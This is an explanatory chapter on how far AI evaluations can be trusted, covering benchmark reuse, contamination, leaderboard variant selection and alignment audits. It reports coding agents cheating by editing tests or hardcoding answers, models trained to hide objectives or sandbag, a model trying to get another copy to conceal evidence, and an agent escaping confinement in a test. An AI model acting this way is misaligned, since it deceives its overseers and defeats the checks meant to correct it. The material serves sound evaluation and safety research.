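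A judge's error rates can change this much in practice. *ImpossibleBench* measured how well language models detect cheating by coding agents. It created known cases by altering the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so any pass is cheating. To check the altered SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the tests on both the original human fix and the unrepaired code, and removed any task that either one passed.

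The language models caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on short, self-contained programming problems, but only 42 to 65% on the more complex tasks from SWE-bench. An evaluator who had validated a detector on the short problems would expect it to miss about 12 in 100 cheating attempts, but it could miss 35 to 58 in 100 on the SWE-bench tasks. These figures cover only sensitivity. To correct a measured cheating rate, the evaluator would also need to know how often the detector flags an agent that didn't cheat.

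*ImpossibleBench* also found a reason to expect differences between systems, as well as between kinds of task. On one set of SWE-bench tasks, changing the test files accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer. If a detector catches 95% of changed test files and 50% of other cheating, it will catch 86% of a system's cheating when changed test files make up 80% of it, but only 64% when they make up 30%. The detector's sensitivity therefore differs between the two systems even though it is equally good at spotting each method in both.

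### Audits tested on planted flaws

In an alignment audit, investigators look for hidden or unintended behaviour in an AI system. Researchers test audit methods by training a model to have a particular flaw and asking auditors who don't know what the flaw is to find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested human auditors on a model they had trained to exploit errors in how its training scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another test that year, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only send prompts to the models and read the replies could not identify the ones that were underperforming on purpose. But human teams are expensive, and a team that knows the answer for a model cannot be tested on that model again.

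Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to audit. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treat everyone else normally, and others subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

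The auditing agent questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeds if a language model decides that any guess is right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool. With this tool, another AI model writes the openings of plain-text passages, and the audited model continues them instead of answering as an assistant. Another tool, which alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest, reduced success to 22.3%, partly because models then often admitted to faults they didn't have.

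The agent's success depended even more on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession. It found the behaviour in only 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations with the stronger training, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Most of the best tool's advantage came from the document-trained models, which had learned from the same kind of plain text that the tool gives them to continue.

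The researchers had also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all with the weaker training against confession. One of their examples of a tool making the difference involves one of those 12, a model that is quietly sceptical of AI regulation. Some of the tools' advantage on the easier models may therefore come from having been tuned on those 12.

Testing a tool on its own is not enough either, because an audit can fail even when its tool works. One tool breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can read. An auditing agent used it on a model that cheats at impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The tool found a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

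These detection rates measure only sensitivity, because nine wrong guesses don't lower the agent's score if the tenth is right. To learn how often an audit raises false alarms, researchers have to include models with nothing planted in them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the methods that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. An audit that catches only half of such saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight, and one that wrongly flags half of harmless models would still clear both one time in four.

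The difference between detection rates matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden flaw, and her audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 51.3% of such flaws, a clean result reduces the chance to about 5%. If it catches 22.2%, the chance is still about 8%. She should use the rate for the planted flaws that most resemble naturally occurring ones, but Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows yet which those are. They recommend testing audit tools on models made in many different ways.

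Real flaws may be harder to find. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internal workings, and other researchers have found this change fairly easy to read. A flaw that develops gradually over the whole of training may be more spread out. Most of the results in *AuditBench* also come from variants of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic's three saboteur models were not trained to hide their sabotage, so the researchers draw conclusions only about overt sabotage.

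However, the models in *AuditBench* were specially trained not to confess, and a model with a naturally occurring flaw may not have learned to hide it so well. The underlying model also had some odd behaviours before any flaws were planted. If the auditing agent reports one of these, the finding is real, but the scoring doesn't count it as a success. Even if detection rates don't transfer to real flaws, planted flaws are useful for rejecting tools. If a tool can't find planted flaws, which are probably easier to find than real ones, auditors have a good reason not to rely on it.

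GPT-5.6 Sol provides some evidence about flaws that nobody planted. METR and OpenAI both observed it misbehaving, and OpenAI reported incidents in which it tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR finds it reassuring that they detected this, and thinks they would probably also have detected worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. But the misbehaviour was fairly overt, and unlike in a test with planted flaws, nobody knows how many other flaws the monitoring missed.

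METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It says evaluators can't rule this out with the usual pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

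## What a held-out test guarantees, and what reuse does to it

Suppose the tests for all 500 bugs are fair, so the agent really did fix 80% of them. The manager still has to infer how well it will do on other bugs of the same kind. If nobody used the 500 to build or tune the agent, she can use statistics to estimate how far its success rate on those other bugs is likely to be from 80%, without any theory of how the agent works.

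Freiesleben and Zezulka describe this as inferring one quantity from another. The empirical error is a system's average error on the test cases:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where n is the number of cases, f(xᵢ) is the system's output on case xᵢ, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty under the scoring rule. If a failed repair costs 1 and a successful one costs 0, the agent's empirical error is 100/500, or 20%. The expected error is the average over the whole population that the test cases came from:

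R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where (X, Y) is a random case from that population. Nobody can observe the expected error directly, because the population includes cases that nobody has collected.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify using the first quantity to estimate the second:

1. The test cases are independent of the system. Training on them breaks this condition, and so can choosing between systems by their scores on them.
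2. The cases are independent draws from one population.
3. There are enough cases.

### How far off a score can be

Hoeffding's inequality puts a number on the third condition when the first two hold. The chance that one system's empirical error differs from its expected error by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n).

With 500 cases, the margin is √(3.69/1,000), or about 0.06 (6 percentage points). The manager can be 95% confident that the agent's success rate on bugs of this kind is between 74% and 86%. The earlier comparison with tickets in an urn gave a narrower margin of 3.5 points because it used the observed rate and an approximation that works well for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin because it holds for any rate and any sample size. With either method, halving the margin takes four times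 as many cases.

The second condition is hard to meet. SWE-bench's bugs come from only 12 projects, and bugs in the same project are probably alike. In the extreme case, if each project supplied the same number of bugs and the agent repaired either all or none of a project's bugs, the 500 bugs would count as only 12 draws, and the margin would be 39 points.

None of the three conditions is strictly necessary. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that weaker ones can be enough, depending on how precise the estimate must be. For instance, some dependence between the system and the test cases is tolerable, but it can widen the margin a great deal.

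### Reporting the best of many systems

Now suppose someone tests many agents on the same 500 bugs and tells the manager only about the best. If the evaluator fixed the list of agents before seeing any results, the correction is simple. The chance that at least one score is badly off is no larger than the sum of the chances for each. For k systems, as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write it, the limit becomes 2k exp(−2ε²n). With 10,000 systems,

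ε = √(ln(2 × 10,000/0.05) / 1,000) ≈ 0.11.

The margin grows from 6 points to 11, and it now covers all 10,000 scores at once, including the highest. Luck can still raise the top score, as with the lucky coin-tosser, but the margin limits how much. If 10,000 agents all had a true success rate of 80% and succeeded or failed independently, the best of them would score about 87%. Bringing the margin back to 6 points would require about 1,750 bugs, a modest increase given the number of agents.

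### Choosing the next system by the last score

Developers seldom fix their list in advance. They look at a score, change the system and test it again. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows the simple correction fails in this case.

A developer who knows nothing about a subject could submit 500 sets of random guesses to a test of 500 yes/no questions with hidden answers, and get a score for each set. About half would score above 50% by luck. If she kept those and answered each question the way most of them did, she would score about 71%, even though the roughly 250 sets she kept average only about 51.8%. On new questions, she would still average 50%.

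If she had fixed 501 submissions in advance, the margin would have been 10 points, and a system that was only guessing would have been very unlikely to score above 60%. But she built the last submission from the earlier scores, so she couldn't have listed it beforehand. For k submissions, the error from this attack grows with √(k/n), far faster than the margin for a fixed list, which grows with √((ln k)/n).

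Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated version of the leaderboard used by Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard, which scored 4,000 of 12,000 random answers, gave the final submission a strongly inflated score, while the submission's accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed close to 50%. Few developers would do this on purpose, but keeping every change that raises the score and dropping the rest is a milder version of the attack.

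The damage depends on how much the developers learn from the test. A score on 500 bugs has 501 possible values, so ten scores can form 501¹⁰ sequences, each of which could lead to a different system. Correcting for that many systems gives a margin of about 26 points. If the developers had learned only "better" or "not better" each time, there would be 2¹⁰ sequences and a margin of about 10 points. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) develops this counting argument and a related one from the mathematics of privacy, which aims to give answers that depend very little on any single case.

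Their reusable holdout applies the idea by letting developers use their training data freely but reach the test cases only through a program that compares a system's results on the two sets. If the results are close, the program reports only that they are. If they are far apart, it returns a figure with random noise added. The number of comparisons it can safely report grows exponentially with the number of test cases, as long as the developers don't overfit too often.

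Blum and Hardt propose a remedy for competitions called the Ladder. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Suppose the margin is one point and the best published score is 80%. A version that scores 80.6% leaves the published score at 80%, while one that scores 81.8% raises it to 82%, rounded to the nearest point. The participant never sees the 0.6-point gain, which may well have been luck, so she can't build on it. The published score can rise only about a hundred times, however many versions she submits.

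The Ladder guarantees less than an accurate score for every system. Other researchers have shown that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient method can score many more than n² systems accurately when they are chosen in this way. The Ladder's worst-case guarantee is also loose, allowing an error of more than 40 points for 1,000 submissions on 500 cases. It did much better than this when Blum and Hardt attacked it. Its error was no larger than one would expect from scoring the same number of random guesses. A participant with several accounts can weaken the Ladder, because *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

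### What years of reuse did to ImageNet

In practice, reuse has often done less harm than this theory allows. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled images used to test how well programs identify what an image shows. By 2019, researchers had been tuning programs on the same test images for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both collections in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedures as closely as they could. They took images from the same sources, and for ImageNet from a similar period, and gave the people labelling them the same instructions. Then they ran old and new programs on both the original and the new test sets.

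Every program did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The order of the programs, however, hardly changed. These are some of the ImageNet results:

| Program | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
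| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts. The first is sampling error on the new test, which was at most about 1 point for 10,000 images. The second is the adaptivity gap, which is how much tuning on the old images had inflated the old scores. The third is the distribution gap, which arises if the new images come from a slightly different population.

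Recht and colleagues think the distribution gap explains most of the drop. Later programs' advantage over earlier ones grew on the new images. If tuning had caused the drop, that advantage should have shrunk, because later programs had presumably been through more rounds of tuning on the old images. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a program that was 10 points better on the old test was about 11 points better on the new one. The researchers could also recover the old accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images. It seems the new images were slightly harder, despite the effort to match the old ones.

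Results from Kaggle competitions are similar. The site reuses one part of the hidden data to score submissions during a competition and keeps another part for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt examined a competition about photo quality with 1,785 scored submissions from 200 teams. The top 50 did slightly worse on the reused part than on the final part, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues made the same comparison across more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

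Blum and Hardt suggest one reason. If developers use the test only to check whether their latest version is clearly better than their previous best, they are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. Competing systems also resemble each other, which probably helps. The best submissions in the photo competition failed on nearly the same cases, and 10,000 systems that make the same mistakes offer far fewer chances for a lucky score than the same number of independent ones. Neither reason protects against someone who uses the test specifically to find a high score.

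### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard for language models. Anyone can type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 10 points should win just over 51%.

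*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in one month before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been identical, the highest score would have been too high on average, because it would have gone to whichever variant happened to get the most favorable votes. If each score had a margin of error of 20 points either way, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average.

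To test this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice without telling the operators. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher score will tend to overstate its model's performance.

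How much this matters is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing but give inconsistent figures for it, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objects that the original simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and puts the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Much of the disagreement may be about how noisy the scores are. The duplicate models had margins of error of about 20 points, but a bias of 11 points from 50 identical variants would imply margins of about 10.

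Arena also points out that the public keeps voting after a model's release. These new votes dilute the bias because they weren't used to choose the variant. For example, adding 3,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones reduces a bias of 11 points to 5 or 6. Arena said that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

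*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note on the dispute, distinguishes picking a lucky score from picking a better model. Variants often differ in quality, and helping a company find its best one is a proper use of a benchmark. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them. The two versions' intervals overlap slightly, so the gap may be partly luck, but part of it may also be a real difference in quality.

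If the released model is a real improvement, someone deciding whether to use it can ignore how many variants the company discarded. That number does matter to someone asking which company builds better models. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a weaker family of models outranks a stronger one because its developer could choose from many variants while its competitor submitted only one. They recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to, say, three private variants at a time. Arena says any company may already test as many as its capacity allows. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the paper's contributors had submitted models to the leaderboard and Arena was defending its own product.

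### Public and held-out tasks in 2026

A benchmark's designers can check for tuning by publishing some tasks and withholding others. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of how well AI agents work in teams that was split this way. In one kind of task, a teammate urges the agent to take an unsafe shortcut. Wu and colleagues released 160 tasks and kept 80 private, then tested 18 models on all of them. They also ran 6 of the models with more computation for reasoning, giving 24 sets of results.

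The public and held-out scores differed by 2.7 points on average, and they ranked the 24 almost identically, with a Kendall's τ of 0.88. τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 0.88 means the rankings agreed on about 94% of pairs.

The exceptions included the models at the top of the table. At the default settings, Gemini 4 Argon led GPT-6 Astra by 78.7 to 76.9 on the public tasks but trailed it by 72.7 to 75.8 on the held-out ones. Argon's drop of 6 points could be due to chance, since its two scores had margins of 4.0 and 6.4 points, so it doesn't show that Google tuned the model to the public tasks. Agreement is also fairly easy to achieve when scores range from about 20 to 80 points, and it doesn't help anyone choose between two models 2 points apart.

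These results come from the benchmark's launch, before developers had time to tune to the public tasks. They are good evidence that the public and held-out tasks are about equally difficult, so they are a useful baseline. If a later model does far better on the public tasks, Wu and colleagues will have reason to suspect tuning or leaked test cases. Even the held-out tasks may not be entirely new to the models, because 146 of the 240 tasks are adapted from existing benchmarks and datasets.

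### Which population the guarantee covers

A private test can satisfy the independence condition and still mislead people if its cases come from a different population than they think. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explores this with a simulated market in which six AI companies develop models, an evaluator scores them on 13 benchmarks, and 51 groups of customers choose between them. The simulation also includes investors, a regulator and the media. Each model has six abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety, and each benchmark weights them differently. Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and how well it served the customers whose needs were closest to what that benchmark tested.

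Replacing public benchmarks with private ones shrank the gap on 10 of the 13 and widened it on the other 3, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. In the simulation, a private test weights the abilities slightly differently from its public version. Suppose a public clinical test gives 65% of the weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning. A model with 60 points for knowledge and 80 for reasoning scores 67. If the private version weights them equally, the same model scores 70, although it is no more useful to a clinic. If its score was already too high, the private test makes the error larger.

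Dave and colleagues checked the simulator in several ways, guided by Sargent's work on validating simulations. They compared a version in which language models made the decisions for the companies, investors and regulator with one in which fixed rules did. The two versions agreed on the direction of the change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks. The researchers also ran a control in which the tests were private but the weights stayed the same. Each benchmark's gap then widened in only 40 to 70% of runs, with no stable pattern, so the weights rather than the secrecy seem to have caused the result.

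These checks show how the result arises inside the simulation, but they don't validate it in the sense modellers use, because the researchers had no real market to compare it with. They chose the weights themselves, and both versions of the simulation used the same scoring rules. Which benchmarks got worse also depended on the mix of benchmarks and customers. Dave and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis for others to test and say it doesn't predict any real market. The result is still a useful warning that secrecy can make it harder for outsiders to see what a test measures.

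Hoeffding's margin allows for luck in drawing the cases, but not for drawing them from the wrong population. The manager can be 95% confident that the agent repairs 74 to 86% of bugs like the 500 it was tested on, but in the first section's example it repairs only 52% of her company's. If she tests it on a random sample of 50 of the company's own bugs, the margin is 19 points. If it repairs 26 of them, she can be 95% confident that its success rate there is between 33% and 71%. That range is wide, but it is entirely below 80%, so she can conclude that the 80% doesn't apply to her company.

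## Test cases that leak into training data

The manager's margin of 6 points rests on the assumption that nobody used the 500 bugs to build or tune the agent. Developers can use test cases this way without knowing it. In pretraining, the first stage, they produce a base model by training it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection gathered largely from the web. In post-training, they use much smaller sets of examples to teach the model to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools. Test cases can enter the training data at either stage, and an agent may also come across the answers during the test.

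### How test cases reach a system

The SymPy bug from the first section could leak into training data by several routes. GitHub holds the bug report, the discussion, the fix, and the hidden tests, which the maintainers published with the fix. Anyone who gathers code from GitHub for training is likely to collect the tests, and may collect them again from the benchmark's own files.

Removing those files leaves other copies. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets. Developers also train models on the output of other models, so a model that has memorised a test may pass some of it on to a second model whose developers never used the benchmark. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026)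 also lists teaching materials, worked solutions and fine-tuning sets that contain benchmark-like questions as sources of leakage. Some developers may also include test questions in training data on purpose.

An agent with internet access can look up answers it never saw in training. Chivers reported in a Semafor newsletter that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped its confinement during a cybersecurity test whose answers were freely available online. Evaluators can block this route more easily than the others. In *DoGBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write software documentation, the agents work in sealed environments that can connect only to the model's provider. The researchers also disguised the projects' identities and checked by hand any answer that looked suspiciously like the published one. They found no confirmed copying.

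### Searching the data and probing the model

A developer who has the training data can search it for test cases. Simple filters look for long runs of identical words, but paraphrased questions can get past them, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes. Some developers therefore use language models as reviewers. Nvidia checked the training data for its Nemotron 3.5 models against 30 benchmarks, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). A judge model reads one training sample and one benchmark question, and decides whether training on the sample would give an unfair advantage. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) instructs the reviewer to read both tasks in full before drawing a conclusion from a high similarity score. Judge models make mistakes, and they don't check for benchmarks that are not on the developer's list.

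Outsiders seldom have the training data, so Reddy and Karmakar searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They flagged a question if the search results contained its correct answer and more than 30% of its eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions, which were therefore available to anyone collecting web text, but this doesn't show that any particular model trained on them.

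Other methods examine the model. One looks at its loss on the test questions, which measures how badly it predicts the text:

loss = −(1/T) Σ ln pₜ,

where T is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and pₜ is the probability the model gave to the t-th token before seeing it. A model that gives every token a probability of 5% has a loss of 3.00, and one that gives every token 50% has a loss of 0.69. Unusually low loss suggests that the model has seen the text before, but some text is just easy to predict. A method that Oren and colleagues published in 2024 avoids this problem by using the order of the questions. A model that has never seen a benchmark has no reason to find the published order more probable than a shuffled one. If the published order beats 99 random shuffles, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 100. Both methods need the model's probabilities, which companies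 often don't release.

Anyone who can send a model questions can check for leaks by asking it to complete a test case from its first half or fill in a missing part. Reddy and Karmakar masked either a wrong answer option or one word of the question, and this flagged 72.5% of the same 513 questions, averaged over six models. They compare the models' success with random guessing, which would find the missing word about once in 50,000 tries. That baseline is far too low, because language models learn to predict missing words. Any competent reader can finish "mitochondria supply most of the cell's chemical ..." without having seen the question. A fairer baseline would be the same model's success on new questions of the same kind.

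A model's failure to restore missing text from a test case is also weak evidence that the case was absent from its training data. *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that check chip designs, masks two passages in each of 60 specifications and asks four models to restore them. Recovery was consistently low, which the paper takes as support for a low risk of contamination. But only exact matches count, so a model that remembered a passage but changed one word would appear not to know it. A model might also remember how to solve a task without being able to recite its description.

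These probes are especially unreliable for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In Reddy and Karmakar's tests, DeepSeek-R1 never restored a masked word or option exactly, while DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, restored 60% of the words and 20% of the options. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that R1 has memorised the questions more diffusely. A simpler explanation is that the scoring program misread R1's long answers. This would also explain why, in a related test, R1 got only 29% of ordinary multiple-choice questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Either way, the probe cannot reliably show whether the questions leaked into R1's training data.

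Wang and colleagues found in a 2025 paper on reasoning models that post-training can also make leaks harder to detect. This is plausible because most detection methods look for traces of the original wording. Training that rewards correct answers in any wording could weaken those traces without reducing the model's advantage on the leaked cases.

Repeated sampling can also help detect leaked questions. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) deliberately contaminated a model and asked it each question 50 times. Its answers were nearly identical on leaked questions but varied on others.

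Evaluators can also write new questions that closely match the benchmark's and see whether scores fall. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and some families of models scored lower on the new version. This method measures how much leakage raised the score, not just whether it happened. However, a drop could also mean that the new questions are harder, as the new ImageNet pictures seem to have been. Testing many models helps distinguish the two causes, because harder questions should lower every model's score, while a drop due to leakage should appear mainly in models that saw the old questions.

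### Base models that recite the test

The most direct evidence of leakage is a model writing out test cases that were not in its prompt. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four public base models a few solved examples followed by a benchmark question. Evaluators normally stop a model once it has answered, but Qin and colleagues let each model continue and compared what it wrote next with the rest of the test set.

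They count a test case as leaked only if the model reproduces the whole question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer together. They ignore differences in capitalization and spacing but don't accept paraphrases. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model must reproduce the reference program itself, so a different program that works doesn't count. They exclude anything that was already in the input.

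Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval. After answering problem 66, it wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order with their solutions, including the misspelling "examble" in problem 67. That would be very hard without training on the test file or a copy of it.

The table shows the share of four benchmarks that each model reproduced, and its average score on all 20 benchmarks with and without credit for leaked cases.

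| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | GPQA | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first to last. But on several other benchmarks, even ERNIE reproduced little or nothing. Qin and colleagues say a result of zero does not show that the training data were clean, because a model may have learned from a test case without reciting it under these conditions.

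A model can also reproduce a test case it never saw in training. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. In one sentence, Sarah is a better surgeon than Maria, so one of them always gets the easier cases, and its pair replaces "easier" with "harder". A model that reads the first sentence can therefore write the second, and all four models reproduced 13 to 14% of this benchmark. The researchers don't treat these matches as evidence of leakage, but they deduct them from the adjusted scores. These deductions account for over a third of the small drops in DeepSeek's and Hy3's scores.

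### What the adjusted score means

Giving no credit for a leaked case assumes that the model would have failed it without the leak. This is the harshest possible assumption, and it is sometimes absurd. HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems as HumanEval, with more tests and its own reference programs. ERNIE reproduced nearly all the questions in both, but it rarely reproduced the HumanEval+ reference programs, so only 6.1% of HumanEval+ cases count as leaked. Its adjusted scores are 3.66% on HumanEval and 78.66% on HumanEval+, which cannot both be accurate measures of its ability to solve the same problems.

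According to the published figures, ERNIE got about 76% of the leaked questions right on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 48 and 51% on the whole benchmark, so ERNIE's lead may come entirely from the leaked questions. On GSM8K, ERNIE got about 92% of the leaked problems right and 86% of the others, which suggests that it could have solved most of the leaked ones anyway, even though its adjusted score is only 17%. These comparisons are rough, because the leaked questions might be easier than the rest.

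If the strict rule caught every leaked case, and leaks never make a model do worse, ERNIE's average without leakage would be between 68.55 and 85.17. The other models' averages all fall within that range, before and after adjustment. The study therefore shows that ERNIE's first place is unsupported, but it does not show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

The 68.55 is a lower bound only if those assumptions hold, because a leaked case that the rule missed still gets full credit. ERNIE's average falls to 62.94 if reproducing the question and its options counts as a leak, even without the answer, and to 60.93 if reproducing the question alone counts. None of the three rules would detect a paraphrased leak.

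Other researchers try to recover the score a model would have had without contamination by changing how it generates answers, so that it relies less on memorised ones. They usually judge success by whether the corrected model's average score matches that of an uncontaminated model. Hou and colleagues point out that errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this average. Suppose an uncontaminated model would solve each of two questions half the time, and the corrected model solves one 80% of the time and the other 20%. The averages match even though the correction is wrong on both questions. When Hou and colleagues compared the models question by question, earlier corrections worked much less well than their averages had suggested.

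### Recalling hidden test rules

An agent can also learn what the hidden tests require. On 3 November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research published *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, a technical report that was not peer reviewed. They tested Moonshot's newer model, K3.1, on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line. Qin and colleagues report that in 23.3% of its attempts, K3.1 stated rules found only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did.

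Qin and colleagues repeated the test on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. They used a judge model to look for rules that appeared in the hidden tests but not in the instructions or anything the agent had read while working. They also tried writing the start of the model's reasoning for it, so that it began by listing the instructions it had received.

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
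|---|---|---|
| Solving the task normally | 9 of 63 tasks | 1 of 63 tasks |
| Prompted to list its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks | 6 of 66 tasks |

One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. It doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go, but K3.1 listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. In another task, the model considered an extra correction to a measurement of radioactivity in food, then wrote, incorrectly, that its instructions ruled this out. Its answer still passed the hidden test.

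Some of these could be good guesses. Music textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices, and a model asked to list its instructions may make up plausible ones. K3's 6 out of 66 gives some idea of how often that happens, although K3.1 might also be better at guessing. The original report has stronger evidence against guessing. When the researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, K3.1 kept following the old rule. A model guessing from the instructions should have changed its guess.

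Neither study establishes how the model learned the rules. The test files may have been in its training data. Or, if developers trained it by trial and error on the same tasks, it could have learned the rules by seeing which attempts succeeded, without reading the tests. Others can investigate further if they have the model's parameters, which Moonshot planned to publish by 4 November, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

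An agent that recalls a rule from a hidden test can harm someone like the manager, because if it confuses the rule with her instructions, it may do something she told it not to do.

### How much exposure raises a score

An evaluator who finds a leak still doesn't know how many points it added. Reddy and Karmakar estimate that contamination raised MMLU scores by 3 to 5 points, depending on the subject area. They calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by 0.4, and did not measure the effect of exposure. To measure that effect, researchers have to control which test cases are in a model's training data.

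In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored about the same as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of its training data.

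The models had learned only the exact text. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero, the same as for models that had never seen MATH. Randomness in the models' word choice also easily disrupted memorised answers. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40 for models that had seen 1,000 copies and roughly in half for models that had seen 10 or fewer.

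Loss was much more sensitive to leaks than the score was. The researchers fitted a curve to the results of uncontaminated models, which suggested that no amount of computing could bring their loss on the test below about 3.59. Almost every model that had seen a single copy of the test got below that. Checking loss might therefore detect a leak that has added almost nothing to the score.

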